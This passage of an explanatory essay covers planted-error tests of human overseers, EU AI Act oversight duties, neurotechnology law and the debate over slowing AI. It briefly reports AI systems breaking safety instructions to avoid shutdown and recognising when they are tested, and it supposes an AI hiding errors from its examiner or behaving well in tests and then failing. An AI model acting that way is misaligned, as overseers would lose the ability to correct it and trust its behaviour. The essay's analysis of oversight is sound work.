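So her true rate could plausibly be from about 64% to 96%. At one planted error a day, a five-week test would reveal a drop to 20%, but it could easily miss a drop to 70%. With 100 planted errors, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, but the test would take 20 working weeks.

A test like this may also keep the examiner alert, because she sees mistakes more often. Its main weakness is that someone has to invent the errors, so she could become very good at spotting altered dates and still miss an unfamiliar kind of mistake, especially one that an AI had deliberately hidden. She also needs occasional tests with the AI off, since catching planted errors doesn't show that she could do the job without it.

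### What the law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these ideas legal duties. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose among job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and reject their output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

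These duties don't apply yet because an amending law postponed them. Their start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Even when Article 14 applies, it won't set a minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A company could train its examiner, warn her about automation bias and give her a stop button, and she might still miss four out of five wrong decisions. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the law generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. This requirement is more specific, but two people who trust the same machine may make the same mistake.

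The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) identifies a general weakness in human oversight, which is "not operationalized as a measurable requirement." Institutions ask for oversight without specifying how to measure whether it works. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. It also wants evaluators to test the whole system in use, including its users, not just the AI model.

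Planting errors would be one way to test whether overseers notice mistakes in routine decisions. This would be much harder with an AI agent that spends days on a project, because an evaluator would have to decide what counts as a mistake and when the overseer should have noticed it. The panel says methods for overseeing such agents are underdeveloped.

### Laws on brain data and mental autonomy

Laws on neurotechnology (devices that record or alter the activity of the nervous system) mostly protect privacy. Fewer protect a person's control over her own mind, and not all of them are binding.

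| Measure | Legal force | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution, amended in 2021 | Binding | Mental integrity and brain data |
| Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut laws | Binding in those states | Privacy |
| MIND Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025 | A bill | Privacy, initially through a study |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2025 | Not binding | Privacy, autonomy and freedom of thought |
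| EU ban on manipulative AI | Binding since February 2025 | Autonomy |

Chile was the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires lawmakers to protect brain activity and the information it yields. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, then bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv and sued the company over what it did with his recordings. In August 2023, the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. It held that the company needed specific consent to use such data for research, even if it anonymized the data. The case was about recording, so the court did not decide what the constitution requires of a device that alters brain activity.

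American state laws on neural data vary. Colorado generally requires consent before a company processes sensitive data, but it counts neural data as sensitive only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. A company that analyses a customer's mood without trying to identify her might escape the rule. California lets people limit some uses of their neural data, and Montana requires express consent for several uses. Connecticut's protection took effect in July 2026. The MIND Act would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study the problem.

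Privacy laws can protect autonomy indirectly. A headset company that can't sell data on when people are tired will find it harder to help advertisers catch them at a weak moment. But a device can reduce its user's agency without releasing any data. Ruth would lose some agency if her provider raised the AI's share of control over her arm from 0.3 to 0.9, even if it kept every recording secret. An implant that made its owner more compliant could also keep their data private.

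In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It advises against non-therapeutic use by children, whose brains are still developing, and warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. But the recommendation is not legally binding unless a government writes it into law, so a school could ignore it and buy neurotechnology headbands for its pupils. Advocates of "neurorights", such as the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, want legal protection for mental privacy, identity and free will.

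The EU's ban on manipulative AI has more force. It forbids subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions brain interfaces as a possible means. Nora's email shows the ban's limits. A chatbot that gradually changed her opinion of her father's health might do no harm a court would call significant, and she might never know she had anything to complain about.

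### User control or a slower AI industry

Transhumanists tend to favour remedies that give individuals more control. Sandberg's right over one's own body would let Ruth accept or refuse an implant, or have one removed. Hughes would add public funding and safety rules. Someone who shared both views might also want Ruth to have a reliable stop command, a choice about updates and a guarantee of repairs if her provider went bankrupt. These measures mostly protect agency, and they are needed because a company can leave its users without support, as Second Sight did.

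Many AI safety writers think such protections miss the largest danger. Ruth can stop her own arm, but she can't switch off an AI system that runs in a distant data centre and that she never agreed to use. Its developers may be unable to check it. The United Nations panel reports that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. When the United Nations (2026) announced the report, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science can't guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

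These writers want to slow or limit AI until people can control it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, while others would accept a temporary pause or limits on the most capable systems. Governments could try to enforce a limit by controlling computing power, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. According to the panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so an agreement between the two countries would cover most of it. Such an agreement would do less about models that developers have already published, because nobody can recall every copy.

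There is little direct evidence that a long halt would hold. In 1974, biologists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in California the next year. But they were a small community with little money at stake. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, but the leading companies continued. Musk signed the letter, which shows that the labels "transhumanist" and "AI safety" do a poor job of sorting people into opposing camps.

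A transhumanist can object that delaying AI would also harm people. People with ALS often die within a few years of diagnosis, and better AI might restore speech to some of them in time. This is a good argument against halting all AI research, but a limit on the largest general-purpose systems could still allow the much smaller models that decode brain signals. The objection about power is harder to answer, because a government strong enough to stop people from training AI might also stop them from enhancing themselves, or keep the best systems for its own use. Kulveit's group and Buterin share parts of this worry.

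AI safety writers can reply that a right to refuse does little for people in Ana and Ben's position, and that AI developers who enhance themselves may build dangerous systems sooner.

Slowing the most advanced AI wouldn't by itself stop people from losing skills, however. The Polish doctors used a narrow program that marks spots on a screen. Few proposals for a halt would cover such programs, so hospitals could keep using them and trainees could still fail to learn. Practice without AI would address that problem, but no amount of it would let doctors check a future system whose reasoning was beyond any human expert.

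The two approaches can also make each other more effective. By the same crude model that applied to brain interfaces, faster overseers keep their advantage until their work has become harder by the same factor, so the remedies combine like this:

| | Difficulty doubles every 4 months | Difficulty doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseers twice as fast** | 4 months | 24 months |
| **Overseers eight times as fast** | 12 months | 72 months |

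Amplified oversight might make overseers faster, and a limit on AI development might slow growth. Either remedy alone leaves people with two years or less, but both together leave them with six.

Ruth's arm could also need both kinds of protection. Suppose its maker replaces the small model that guides it with a general-purpose AI that also runs a million other people's devices. Ruth should be able to stop her arm and refuse the new version. But if the AI behaves well in every test and then fails in all the devices at once, it may be too late for users to stop them one by one. To prevent that, somebody would have to keep the AI off the market until people could check it.
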